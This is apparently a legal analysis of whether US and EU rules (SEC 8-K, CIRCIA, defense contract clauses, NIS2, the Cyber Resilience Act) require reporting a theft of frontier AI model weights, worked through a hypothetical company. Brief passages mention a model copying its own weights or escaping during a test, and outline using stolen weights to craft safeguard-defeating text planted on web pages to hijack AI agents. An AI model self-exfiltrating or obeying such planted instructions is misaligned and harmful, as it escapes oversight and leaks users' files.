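Item 1.05 applies to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC, mainly those with shares listed in the United States. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* notes that young and small listed companies are not exempt. Foreign companies listed in the United States generally use Form 6-K instead, and must report a material incident there only if they disclose it abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their shareholders.

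| Company | Listing status | Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | Listed for many years | Applies |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 | Applies |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Filed publicly for an offering by June 2026 | Applies once its registration is effective |
| OpenAI | Private and aiming for an offering in September 2026 | Applies once its registration is effective |

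Anthropic is the newest company certain to be covered by these rules. The SEC declared its registration effective on November 18, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin the next day. A theft of Claude's weights in December could therefore require an 8-K, although the same theft in October would not have.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's investors would bear the loss if the weights of xAI's model, Grok, were stolen. Because xAI is part of a rocket and satellite business, it presents the same problem as Google's AI laboratory within Alphabet. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* records that SpaceX had filed a prospectus, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected SpaceX to go public before Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI was still working toward an offering in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead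 of IPOs* (2026).

A company that has filed a prospectus but not yet sold shares owes no 8-K, but it cannot sell shares with a prospectus that misleads buyers by leaving out a material fact. If thieves took a developer's best weights a week before its offering, its lawyers would probably insist on revising the prospectus or delaying the sale.

### Thefts at unlisted developers

A private developer has no duty under Item 1.05, but some of its largest investors and suppliers are listed companies. Amazon, for example, reported $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic was still private. Amazon's net income that quarter was $21.2 billion. A theft that sharply reduced the value of such a stake could matter to Amazon's shareholders.

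Even so, Item 1.05 would probably not require the investor to file. It covers incidents that a company itself experiences, and merely owning shares in the victim does not count. The investor would more likely have to account for the loss in its next quarterly report, by lowering the value of the stake or warning about its prospects. Until then, executives who knew about the theft could not lawfully trade on the information.

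A cloud host is in a different position because the weights may be on its computers. The SEC refused to exempt incidents on third-party systems, and it considers who owns the system irrelevant to whether an incident is material. It says that the cloud provider, its customer, both or neither may have to disclose an incident.

Whether the host must disclose the theft would depend mainly on how the thief got in. If the thief used a password stolen from the developer, the host's security did not fail and its other customers face little risk. If the thief exploited a flaw in the cloud service itself, thousands of other customers could be exposed, and the incident might be material to the host even if the weights were worth little to it. Microsoft or Amazon could then have to file an 8-K about a theft that the private developer could keep quiet. But the host might not learn what the thief took.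 The SEC expects companies to disclose what they know, and generally does not require them to make inquiries beyond their usual channels with business partners.

### Delay for national security

A company can delay its 8-K only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. Other agencies can only ask the Attorney General to make this determination. An ongoing investigation, or an intruder still in the network, is not by itself grounds for delay.

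The first delay lasts up to 30 days from the filing's due date. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more on the same grounds. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension of up to 60 days is available, but only for national security. The maximum total is 120 days, after which the SEC would have to grant any further exemption.

Suppose Company A finds signs that a foreign intelligence service took its weights. The theft is a national security problem, but that alone does not justify delaying disclosure. Under Justice Department guidelines from December 2023, the main question is whether public disclosure would create the risk, not whether the incident does. The service already knows it has the weights, so telling investors would not usually make the stolen copy more dangerous.

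Disclosure could also alert an intruder whom US agencies are watching. If the thief used a flaw that other developers share and nobody can yet fix, news of the theft could prompt other attackers to look for it. F5 learned of its intrusion in August 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay in September, and investors found out in October. Company A would have a good chance of a similar delay if it could point to a comparable danger, but much less chance if the intruder had left and the company had fixed the flaw.

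Company A would also have to request a delay quickly. The FBI, which receives the requests, asks companies to apply immediately after deciding that an incident is material. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the Attorney General to allow delays only in exceptional cases. A theft of frontier weights by a state might well qualify, but during a delay of up to four months, people would go on buying Company A's shares without knowing about the theft.

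### The dispute over the rule

The SEC adopted the rule by three votes to two (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, 2023). Its main reason was that companies were disclosing too little, too late and inconsistently, despite SEC guidance from 2011 and 2018. It also cited evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced, which lets insiders and hackers profit by trading before the news comes out.

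Critics argued from the start that a public filing could alert an intruder that the company had noticed the break-in, and show other attackers where to look. The SEC responded by removing technical details from the form, and accepted that some risk remained. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought this did not address the main problem, because announcing an uncontained incident can be harmful however few details the company gives.

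In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and four other financial industry groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. They argued that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the government, including under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on critical infrastructure. They also argued that the Attorney General's power to delay disclosure is too narrow and cumbersome, that companies had struggled to tell mandatory disclosures from voluntary ones, and that the rule discouraged frank internal discussion. Ransomware gangs, they said, were using the threat of disclosure to extort their victims. In November 2023 one gang complained to the SEC that a victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the gang's attack.

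The SEC had answered the point about confidentiality in 2023, arguing that CIRCIA reports help the government respond to attacks, while an 8-K informs investors, who would never see the confidential report. The complaint about confusion is stronger, because several companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they did not consider material. In May 2024, SEC staff asked companies to put such voluntary reports under Item 8.01 instead, which reduces the problem.

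The petitioners' case for rescinding the rule looks weaker for weight theft than for a typical attack on a bank. Delaying disclosure by a few days may help a bank that is still fighting off an intruder protect its data. Once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, delaying disclosure cannot recover it, though it may still help the company remove the intruder from its network. The extortion argument applies more directly, since a thief could demand payment for not publishing the model. But rescinding the rule would not remove that threat, because publishing the weights would do far more damage than filing an 8-K.

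The petition had not led to repeal by mid-September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described the four-day deadline as current law. The SEC has been reducing other disclosure duties under its chair, Paul Atkins. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) presents the climate proposal as part of a wider effort to tie disclosure more closely to materiality and to weigh its costs against its benefits. In November the SEC also proposed to cut back reporting on executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). This should encourage the banking groups, but Item 1.05 already applies only to material incidents, so it is easier to defend by those standards than the climate rules.

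Without Item 1.05, a listed developer would still have to avoid misleading investors, and it would probably have to address a material theft in its next quarterly or annual report. Shareholders could wait weeks or months to learn of the theft, instead of days, depending on when in the quarter it occurred.

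## Reports to US cybersecurity and contracting agencies

The federal government is also preparing to require companies to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. These reports would be confidential, unlike a Form 8-K. Company A does not have this duty yet, because the rule that would create it was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. If the rule takes effect as CISA proposed it, Company A would very likely have to report the theft within 72 hours, even though nobody has been hurt and regardless of whether its management considers the theft material. Some government contracts already require companies to report incidents, but these requirements protect the government's information, which usually does not include a developer's weights.

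### How an AI developer could be covered

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) creates the duty to report to CISA. The statute, codified under *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), sets the deadlines but leaves CISA to define who must report and which incidents must be reported. A covered entity must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and meet criteria in CISA's rule.

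AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but information technology is, and CISA reads the sectors broadly. Its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), notes that the food and agriculture sector included more than 935,000 restaurants and similar establishments. Most of the rule's examples of organizations outside every sector are advertising firms, law firms, think tanks and similar bodies. A company that sells access to software over the internet would have difficulty arguing that it is also outside every sector.

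Belonging to a sector is not enough. The proposal lists many further criteria, and a company needs to meet only one. Four of them could apply to a frontier developer:

- **Size:** it is too large to count as a small business in its industry, measured by revenue or number of employees.
- **Federal customers:** it knowingly provides or supports information technology for the federal government.
- **Critical software:** it sells, licenses or maintains software with sensitive powers, such as running with elevated privileges or controlling access to data, or software that directly depends on such components.
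- **Defense contracts:** its contracts require it to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

Company A qualifies on size alone, because its annual revenue of more than $500 million exceeds the small-business limit for software companies, which is in the tens of millions of dollars.

The other criteria matter for smaller developers. A startup with 40 employees and one very capable model would be covered if it knowingly sold a chat service to a single federal agency, since the proposal sets no minimum contract value. The software criterion is harder to apply. A coding agent that runs commands on a customer's servers plausibly has "direct or privileged access" to computing resources, one of the listed powers, while a chatbot that only returns text has no special access to a customer's computers. A small developer with no federal customers and no product that meets the software criterion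 could fall outside the rule even if its model is very dangerous.

CISA's reasoning would support covering that developer too. In discussing the factors Congress told it to consider, CISA writes that an organization could be covered because it holds sensitive intellectual property whose compromise would seriously harm national or economic security, even if the theft would not help anyone disrupt infrastructure. Frontier weights fit that description well. But none of the proposed criteria is based directly on holding valuable intellectual property, so a developer has to qualify in some other way.

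### Is copying weights a "substantial cyber incident"?

A covered entity would have to report any "substantial cyber incident", which the proposal defines as a cyber incident that leads to at least one of these effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the entity's information system or network
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
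- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

Company A's services kept running, so the theft caused no disruption and had no obvious effect on operational safety. Unless the thief came in through a supplier, the duty to report depends on whether copying the weights counts as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

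The theft of terabytes of Company A's most sensitive data was very probably a substantial loss of confidentiality. CISA uses a definition of confidentiality that includes protecting proprietary information, and says that whether a loss is substantial will depend on factors such as the type and volume of data, the impact and the duration. It expects a "meaningful exfiltration of data" to qualify in most cases. Its examples of incidents that would probably be reportable include deliberately taking sensitive data without authorization, for instance by downloading it to a flash drive or an online storage account.

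CISA treats a serious data theft as a loss of the information system's confidentiality. A lawyer could still object that the statute refers to the confidentiality of a system, whereas Company A lost the confidentiality of some files. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a court might reject CISA's interpretation. But Congress told CISA to consider the type, volume and sensitivity of the data at issue, which would make little sense if data theft did not count.

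The answer is less clear when the stolen weights are less valuable, such as those of a three-year-old model that free models have since overtaken. CISA accepts that some data thefts may not be substantial at first, but says they can become substantial if the thief leaks the data or credibly threatens to. The developer might therefore not have to report the theft when it happens, but have to report it months later if the thief credibly threatens to publish the weights.

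The harm to confidentiality must also have actually happened. If Company A had blocked Monday's transfer before any data left, it would have had no theft to report. It might still have had to report the intrusion, because CISA would typically treat an outsider's persistent access to a system as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

The first three effects count regardless of their cause. An employee's theft would be reportable and so, on a natural reading, would a model's unauthorized copying of its own weights, even without the deception or increased catastrophic risk that California requires. The proposal excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, such as an accident during an authorized penetration test. A developer might try to use this exclusion if its model escaped during a security test it had ordered. The exclusion can apply even when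 the harm falls on people who never agreed to the test. In CISA's example, a service provider's authorized test of its own systems accidentally disrupts its customers, and neither the provider nor the customers would have to report. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a break-in at an unrelated company that had not authorized any test of its systems.

CIRCIA also puts the duty to report on the organization that suffers the incident. If the proposed rule had been in force during the Hugging Face hack, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the intrusion, provided that it was a covered entity and the exclusion for authorized tests did not apply. OpenAI would have had to report only if its own systems had suffered a substantial incident.

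Many developers keep their weights on rented cloud computers. If a thief got in by exploiting a flaw in the cloud service, the developer would have to report any resulting access to nonpublic information, whether or not the loss was substantial. CISA wants these reports because one compromised supplier can expose many customers. This part of the definition would not cover a theft that exploited a gap in the developer's own access controls. The cloud provider would have to report only if it was a covered entity and the incident substantially affected its own business, so the developer might have to report when the provider did not.

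None of these tests depends on whether an incident matters to investors. Alphabet could reasonably decide that a theft of Gemini's weights was immaterial and file no 8-K, but under the proposed rule it would still have to report the theft to CISA.

### The 72-hour clock

A covered entity would have 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. The statute sets this period and bars CISA from requiring a report sooner. Weekends count toward the 72 hours, unlike under the SEC's deadline. Company A confirmed the theft on Wednesday at 09:00, so its report would be due by Saturday at 09:00.

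The reporting period could start earlier, because a reasonable belief does not require confirmation. CISA says that a company must report even before it has established the cause, if it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. Monday's alert alone was probably not enough to support that belief, since the transfer could have been a backup. But if staff had ruled out a backup by Monday evening and found that the files went to an unknown destination, the company would have struggled to argue that its reasonable belief began only on Wednesday. The report would then be due on Thursday evening, at about the time management decided that the loss was material.

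The company would have to describe the affected systems, including their technical details and physical locations, as far as it knew them. It would have to send updates promptly when it learned something substantially new, until it told CISA that the incident was over and fully resolved. It would also have to keep logs and other records for two years, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

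CISA could use the report faster than investors could use an 8-K. The statute gives CISA 24 hours to share a report with other appropriate federal agencies. If the threat is continuing, CISA must immediately look for technical warning signs that it can share without naming the victim. Another developer could then check its network for the same intruder.

The U.S. Code exempts these reports from federal and state freedom-of-information laws and lets the company designate them as proprietary. Regulators also face limits on using a report's contents against the company. A security executive quoted by Poireault points out that this protection does not cover the underlying incident, so a regulator could still investigate the theft using other evidence.

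If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can ask the company for information. If it has no adequate answer after 72 hours, the U.S. Code allows it to issue a subpoena. The government can then go to court, and a federal contractor also risks suspension from government work. But CISA must first suspect an incident, and a quiet theft of weights gives customers nothing to complain about. CISA might therefore not learn of the theft unless the company or an intelligence agency told it.

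### Paying a thief to keep the weights private

A covered entity that pays a ransom after a ransomware attack would have to report the payment within 24 hours of making it. The definition of a ransomware attack covers more than locking a company's files. It includes using malicious code or another digital mechanism to compromise the confidentiality of data in order to extort a payment. An attack in which a thief hacks into Company A, copies the weights and demands $50 million not to publish them fits this definition fairly well.

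The definition fits less well if the extortion was an afterthought. An intelligence service might steal the weights for its own use, and one of its contractors might later demand money from the company to keep quiet. The company could argue that nobody carried out the original attack "to extort a ransom payment". A cautious company would report the payment anyway, since the theft itself would be reportable.

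If a company refuses to pay a ransom demand, the 24-hour reporting deadline does not apply, but the duty to report the theft remains. The proposed definition of a substantial cyber incident excludes mere threats of disruption, but CISA explains that this does not exempt a theft followed by a threat to disclose the stolen data.

Suppose Company A pays on Thursday at noon, before it has reported the theft. Because it paid within 72 hours of forming its reasonable belief, the proposal would let it report the theft and the payment together by Saturday at 09:00. A separate report of the payment would be due on Friday at noon. If Company A paid two weeks later, it would have 24 hours to add the payment to its earlier report. Either way, it would gain very little by paying, because it could not check whether the thief had kept a copy.

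### Where the CIRCIA rule stands

CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for a final rule, and then a target of May 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. The reporting duties begin only on the dates set in the final rule.

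For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Company A could report voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that a federal program can protect the information it submits from disclosure. A voluntary report is therefore somewhat safer with CISA than with California's Office of Emergency Services, where protection for a report of a theft without injury is less certain.

The final text may differ from the 2024 proposal. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft sent to the White House is not public and that nobody outside government knows how much CISA changed the proposal. Poireault quotes a figure of about 316,000 organizations covered by the proposal, and industry groups have pressed CISA to reduce that number.

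CISA has at least considered narrowing the rule. In February 2026, when it announced public town halls, it asked whether it should change or drop the size criterion and which incidents should not count as substantial, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). At the meetings, eventually held in June, many participants called for dropping the size criterion, and several warned that the incident definition would flood CISA with reports of little value. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, report that officials did not commit to changing either the criterion or the definition but kept asking for specific wording and objective criteria. Fein, Skeath and Leslie think technical clarifications are more likely than a substantially different rule.

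Dropping the size criterion would probably make little difference to the largest American developers, which would still be covered if they sold to federal agencies. It would matter more for a developer that sells only to consumers and private companies. A narrower definition of an incident could have a larger effect. Some commenters wanted CISA to require reports only about critical systems, and a developer could argue that a research server holding an unreleased model is not critical. CISA rejected that limit in its 2024 proposal.

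Fein and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether the rule will apply to companies outside the United States, such as the AI developer Mistral. It is also unclear how the rule will fit with other federal reporting duties, though the National Cyber Director said in September that this had received "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

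### Defense contracts

A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, already requires defense contractors to protect certain sensitive but unclassified information and to report some cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering them. According to Poireault, 72,000 contractors and subcontractors report under the clause. In July 2025 the department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the clause has practical relevance for frontier developers.

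The clause covers incidents that affect "covered defense information" or a contractor's system that holds it. Covered defense information is controlled information that the department supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects or develops in performing it. The clause also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide support the department has designated operationally critical.

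A general-purpose model that Company A trained with its own money for the commercial market is not covered defense information, even if the Defense Department is a customer. If the thief copied the model's weights from a research network that held nothing belonging to the department, the clause would not require a report. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products do not include the clause.

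If the same system also held covered defense information, however, Company A would have to report the incident even if the thief had ignored the defense files, because the incident would affect a covered system. The clause also counts incidents with a potentially adverse effect, which is a lower threshold than CIRCIA's. Monday's alert might therefore start the reporting period if the company already had reason to suspect an intruder on that system.

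The weights themselves might be covered if the department paid Company A to adapt a model using controlled technical documents. The company would have developed the adapted weights in performing the contract, and a thief might be able to extract parts of the documents from them. The clause predates this kind of work and does not mention weights, so a developer would be wise to settle the question in the contract before training begins.

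Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, a company subject to the defense clause, even through a small contract, would be a covered entity. It would have to report to CISA a substantial incident anywhere in the company, including on a purely commercial research network. The defense clause itself covers only incidents connected with defense information or critical support.

### The rule for other federal contractors

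Most civilian agencies do not yet have an equivalent of the defense clause, but proposed rules would create one. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes the proposal, which would require contractors to report unauthorized access to "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours of discovering it. This category includes Social Security numbers and details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Procurement lawyers told Starks in October 2026 that the rules could arrive by the end of the year and would probably be final before President Trump's term ends.

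An earlier draft allowed eight hours and required contractors to report suspected incidents. The current version matches CIRCIA's 72 hours, though the Aerospace Industries Association has asked for 30 days. Contractors would apparently report to a contact at each agency they work for, so a developer with several agencies' data on one server might have to notify all of them.

Controlled information is information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf. A company's own trade secrets do not fall into this category merely because the government would want them protected. If Company A gave a federal agency a copy of its weights for safety testing, the agency might have to treat that copy as controlled information, but the original on Company A's server would remain private property. The table shows how both sets of contract rules would probably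 apply to different thefts.

| What the thief reached | Defense clause | Proposed civilian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial weights on a network with no government data | No report | No report |
| Commercial weights on a server that also held controlled government data | Report if the data was covered defense information, even if the thief left it alone | Report if the thief accessed the data |
| Weights adapted for an agency using its controlled data | Possibly reportable | Possibly reportable |
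| Chat logs in which officials had entered controlled data under a contract | Report if the data was covered defense information | Report |

Variant 1 of the Company A case belongs in the first row. Variant 2 could belong in the last row if some of the 40,000 people were officials using the chat service under a government contract. This is less likely because developers often run separate versions of their products for government customers.

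Company A might also struggle to tell whether the logs contained controlled information. An industry source told Starks that agencies do not always mark it clearly, and an official who pastes text into a chat window may well leave out the marking. A mistake could be expensive, because lawyers expect the rules to expose contractors with inadequate security to penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A company's report of a theft might be the government's first evidence that the company had not met the security standards in its contract.

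## EU cybersecurity law: NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU already has a general duty to report cyber incidents, while the United States is still preparing one. The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires many companies to send a first warning within 24 hours. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, the theft of a trade secret is reportable in itself. Company A would probably have to report under NIS2, even though nobody is hurt and its services are running normally. The Cyber Resilience Act sets almost the same deadlines, but its purpose is to protect the users of products. The theft of an unreleased model does not obviously make any product less safe to use.

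### Is an AI developer on the NIS2 list?

NIS2, formally *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), covers only the types of organization listed in its two annexes, such as electricity suppliers and postal services. The annexes do not list AI developers, so the law applies to Company A only if the company also belongs to a listed type, most likely cloud computing service providers.

The directive defines a cloud service as one that lets customers remotely access, and administer on demand, "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, explain these terms. Computing resources include software and applications as well as servers, and cloud services include software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet). On-demand administration can mean obtaining capacity, such as server time, without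 help from the provider's staff. Resources are shareable if many customers use the same equipment but the provider processes each customer's work separately.

Company A's API fits this description well. A customer opens an account and sends as many requests as it is willing to pay for, while Company A's servers assign more processors as demand rises and keep each customer's requests apart. The chat service fits less well because a person who types a question is not administering anything, and Company A could argue that it sells answers rather than computing. But many ordinary online programs give their users no more control, and according to the recitals, new kinds of cloud service are expected to appear. Company A sells both services, so the API alone is probably enough to bring it within NIS2.

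Two other types could cover some developers. A company whose AI agents administer customers' servers might be a managed service provider, meaning one that runs or maintains other organizations' IT systems. A laboratory that has not yet sold anything might be a research organization, meaning one whose main goal is applied research for commercial use. The trade-secret rule applies to cloud and managed service providers but not to research organizations.

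Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell conventional cloud computing, and Meta runs social networks, which are also on the list. The meaning of "cloud" therefore matters most for developers whose main business is AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

NIS2 generally exempts small companies. A company is too large for the exemption if it has at least 50 employees, or if its annual turnover and its balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A subsidiary normally has to include its parent's staff and revenue. The recitals let countries disregard the parent if the subsidiary is independent, for example because it uses separate IT systems. Company A's subsidiary would struggle to show that it is independent, because it sells models that Company A develops.

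Some small companies are covered anyway, for instance if a disruption of their service could seriously affect public safety. These exceptions mostly concern what would happen if a service stopped, so they would rarely cover a small startup with few customers, even if its model is dangerous and the theft of its weights might have a large effect on the public.

### Which country's law applies

A cloud provider answers to one EU country, the one where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, as Company A probably does, it answers to the EU country where it carries out cybersecurity operations. If that test does not identify a country, it answers to the one where it has its EU office with the most employees.

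NIS2 applies to a foreign developer that offers cloud services in the EU, even if it has no office there. The developer must appoint a representative in one of the EU countries where it offers the services. If it does not, any of those countries can take legal action against it.

It matters which country has jurisdiction over a developer because NIS2 is a directive, which governments have to turn into national law. They had until October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not fully done so. One was Ireland, where many American technology companies have their main EU subsidiary. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a developer in a country that still had no such law would probably not have to report a theft under NIS2.

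Countries may also adopt stricter rules than the directive, such as a shorter deadline or a duty to report near misses. For cloud providers, a directly applicable EU regulation specifies which incidents are significant, so this part of the test varies little between countries. For a research organization, whether an incident is significant depends more on how the national authority interprets the directive's general wording.

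### The test for a significant incident

NIS2 requires companies to report significant incidents. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so copying secret weights qualifies. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption of the company's services, financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people or organizations. Unlike California's SB 53, NIS2 does not require the harm to have already happened.

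For cloud providers and ten other types of digital business, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) replaces this general wording with specific criteria. An incident is significant if it meets any one of them. The most relevant to a theft of weights are:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
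- the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets
- death or considerable damage to someone's health
- malicious access that could severely disrupt operations
- for cloud providers, a malicious compromise of data related to the provision of the service.

The first three criteria also cover an incident that is capable of causing the result but does not. If an intruder gained access to the server that held Company A's weights, but staff cut the connection before any files left, Company A would probably have to report the incident because it could have led to the exfiltration of a trade secret. If the company had blocked the intruder at the login page, the event would be a near miss, which the directive does not require companies to report.

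The financial criterion might cover the theft too. The limit is €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower, so it is €500,000 for any company with turnover above €10 million. The European Commission counts lost revenue, staff overtime, lawyers, forensic specialists and compensation to customers as direct losses, but not fines or later security improvements. Investigating an intrusion at a frontier developer could plausibly cost more than €500,000, even if the company lost no customers.

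### Weights as trade secrets

The trade-secret criterion may be the general rule that best fits a silent theft of model weights, because it does not depend on injury, disruption, investors' opinions or personal data.

Under the EU's trade secrets directive, Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

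Company A's weights easily meet the first two conditions. API customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, and exclusive control of the weights lets Company A charge for access. Weights remain a trade secret until the developer publishes them, even if it already plans to do so. An old model is harder to classify, because its weights may be secret but worth very little once better models are free.

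A company would be unwise to try to avoid reporting by arguing that it had not taken reasonable steps to protect the weights, because it would be admitting that it lacked the appropriate security measures that NIS2 also requires. The law does not require perfect security, and a successful theft does not prove that the precautions were unreasonable.

Company A has two better arguments. The first is that Article 23 refers to incidents with a significant impact on the provision of services, and no service uses the unreleased model. The second is that an implementing regulation cannot extend the directive, so Company A could ask a court to limit the trade-secret criterion to secrets connected with a service. However, Article 23 also counts financial loss to the company as a form of significant impact, and the Commission's criterion is not limited to secrets connected with a service, so the authority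 would probably have the stronger case.

The other argument is about whose secret the thief took. The criterion covers trade secrets "of the relevant entity", and an entity is a single company, not a corporate group. The EU subsidiary could say that the weights belong to its American parent, while the parent could say that the subsidiary provides the service in the EU. The authority might reply that the parent also provides the service if it runs the servers, or that the subsidiary lawfully controls the secret under a license. The text is unclear on this, and the answer may depend on the group's internal contracts.

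The group's structure would matter less if the thief had taken a released model. Its weights would be data related to the provision of the cloud service, so any malicious compromise of their confidentiality would be a significant incident, regardless of how many users it affected or who owned the weights.

### Reports after a day, three days and a month

A company sends its NIS2 reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority that the country has chosen. The European Union sets three main steps:

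1. **Early warning:** within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, the company indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. **Notification:** within 72 hours of becoming aware, it gives a first assessment of the severity and impact and, where available, technical signs of the intrusion.
3. **Final report:** within a month of the notification, it describes the incident in detail, its likely cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of handling the incident.

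The authority can ask for further updates in between. It should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, and the company can request advice on containing the damage. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's liability. If disclosure is in the public interest, the authority can inform the public or require the company to do so. It must consult the company first but does not need its consent.

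The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission considers a company aware once it has made a timely initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. An alert alone does not start the deadlines, but the company must still assess it promptly.

If Company A became aware of the theft when staff confirmed it on Wednesday at 09:00, the early warning is due on Thursday at 09:00 and the notification on Saturday at 09:00. The authority would receive the early warning eight hours before management decides whether the loss is material to investors.

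The deadlines could also fall earlier, because an intrusion capable of leading to exfiltration of the weights is enough to trigger them, even if Company A doesn't yet know that the thief copied the weights. If staff were reasonably certain on Tuesday morning that an outsider had access to the server, the early warning would be due on Wednesday morning, at about the time they confirmed the theft. A company that spends two days establishing which files were taken may miss that first deadline.

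NIS2 requires countries to set a maximum fine for large cloud providers of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which AI models are products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than organizations, and it applies directly in every EU country. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but the duty to report incidents began on September 11, 2026. That duty covers products that were already on the market and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

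The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to a "product with digital elements", meaning hardware or software plus any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give a downloadable phone app as an example of a product and exclude software that exists only as an online service. Guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026 draws a similar line. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is generally covered if users operate it on their side, but not if it runs remotely and users only access it.

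The same AI model can therefore be part of a product in one case and a service in another. If Company A offers its chat service only through a website, the service is not a product. If it also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and the servers that run the model for it are part of that product, because the app could not answer questions without them. The same applies to a coding tool that customers install on their computers. The API on its own is a service, and it does not become part of another company's app merely because that app uses it.

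A model that customers download is harder to classify. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as something that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers, not instructions. But a developer usually supplies the weights together with code that runs the model, and the whole package looks like software. Free and open-source models are mostly outside the Act unless their developer makes money from them, and their weights are already public. The classification matters more when, for example, a developer licenses a secret model to a bank that runs it on its own computers.

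Company A has not released the stolen model in any form, so the model is not yet a product. The server that held it probably does not count as remote processing either. Orrick notes that the guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build and test software.

### Does a theft of weights make a product less secure?

Manufacturers must report a severe incident that affects the security of a product. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has put, or could put, malicious code into the product or a user's systems. The attack may take place inside the manufacturer's network, for example when an intruder inserts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates.

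A thief who only copies a model's weights changes nothing in the product, but may learn how to attack it. With the weights, the thief can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the output, and can search automatically for text that defeats the model's safeguards. The thief could then hide that text on a web page. If a customer's AI agent read the page, it might follow the hidden instructions and send the customer's files to the thief. A lawyer could therefore reasonably argue that the theft of a released model's weights is capable of weakening a product.

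A good answer to this argument is that companies already build products on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can study, so a well-designed product should not depend on keeping its weights secret. The theft from the networking company F5 fits the definition better, because it exposed unfixed flaws in customers' equipment. Company A's case is weaker still, since no product uses the stolen model. The thief would have to find attacks that also worked on the company's released models, which is possible if the models are closely related.

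The intruder's ability to change files is a more likely reason for Company A to report. If the intruder could also alter the code or weights of a released product, the incident was capable of introducing malicious code, even if the company later found no changes. Company A would need to find out quickly whether the intruder could write to its systems or only read from them.

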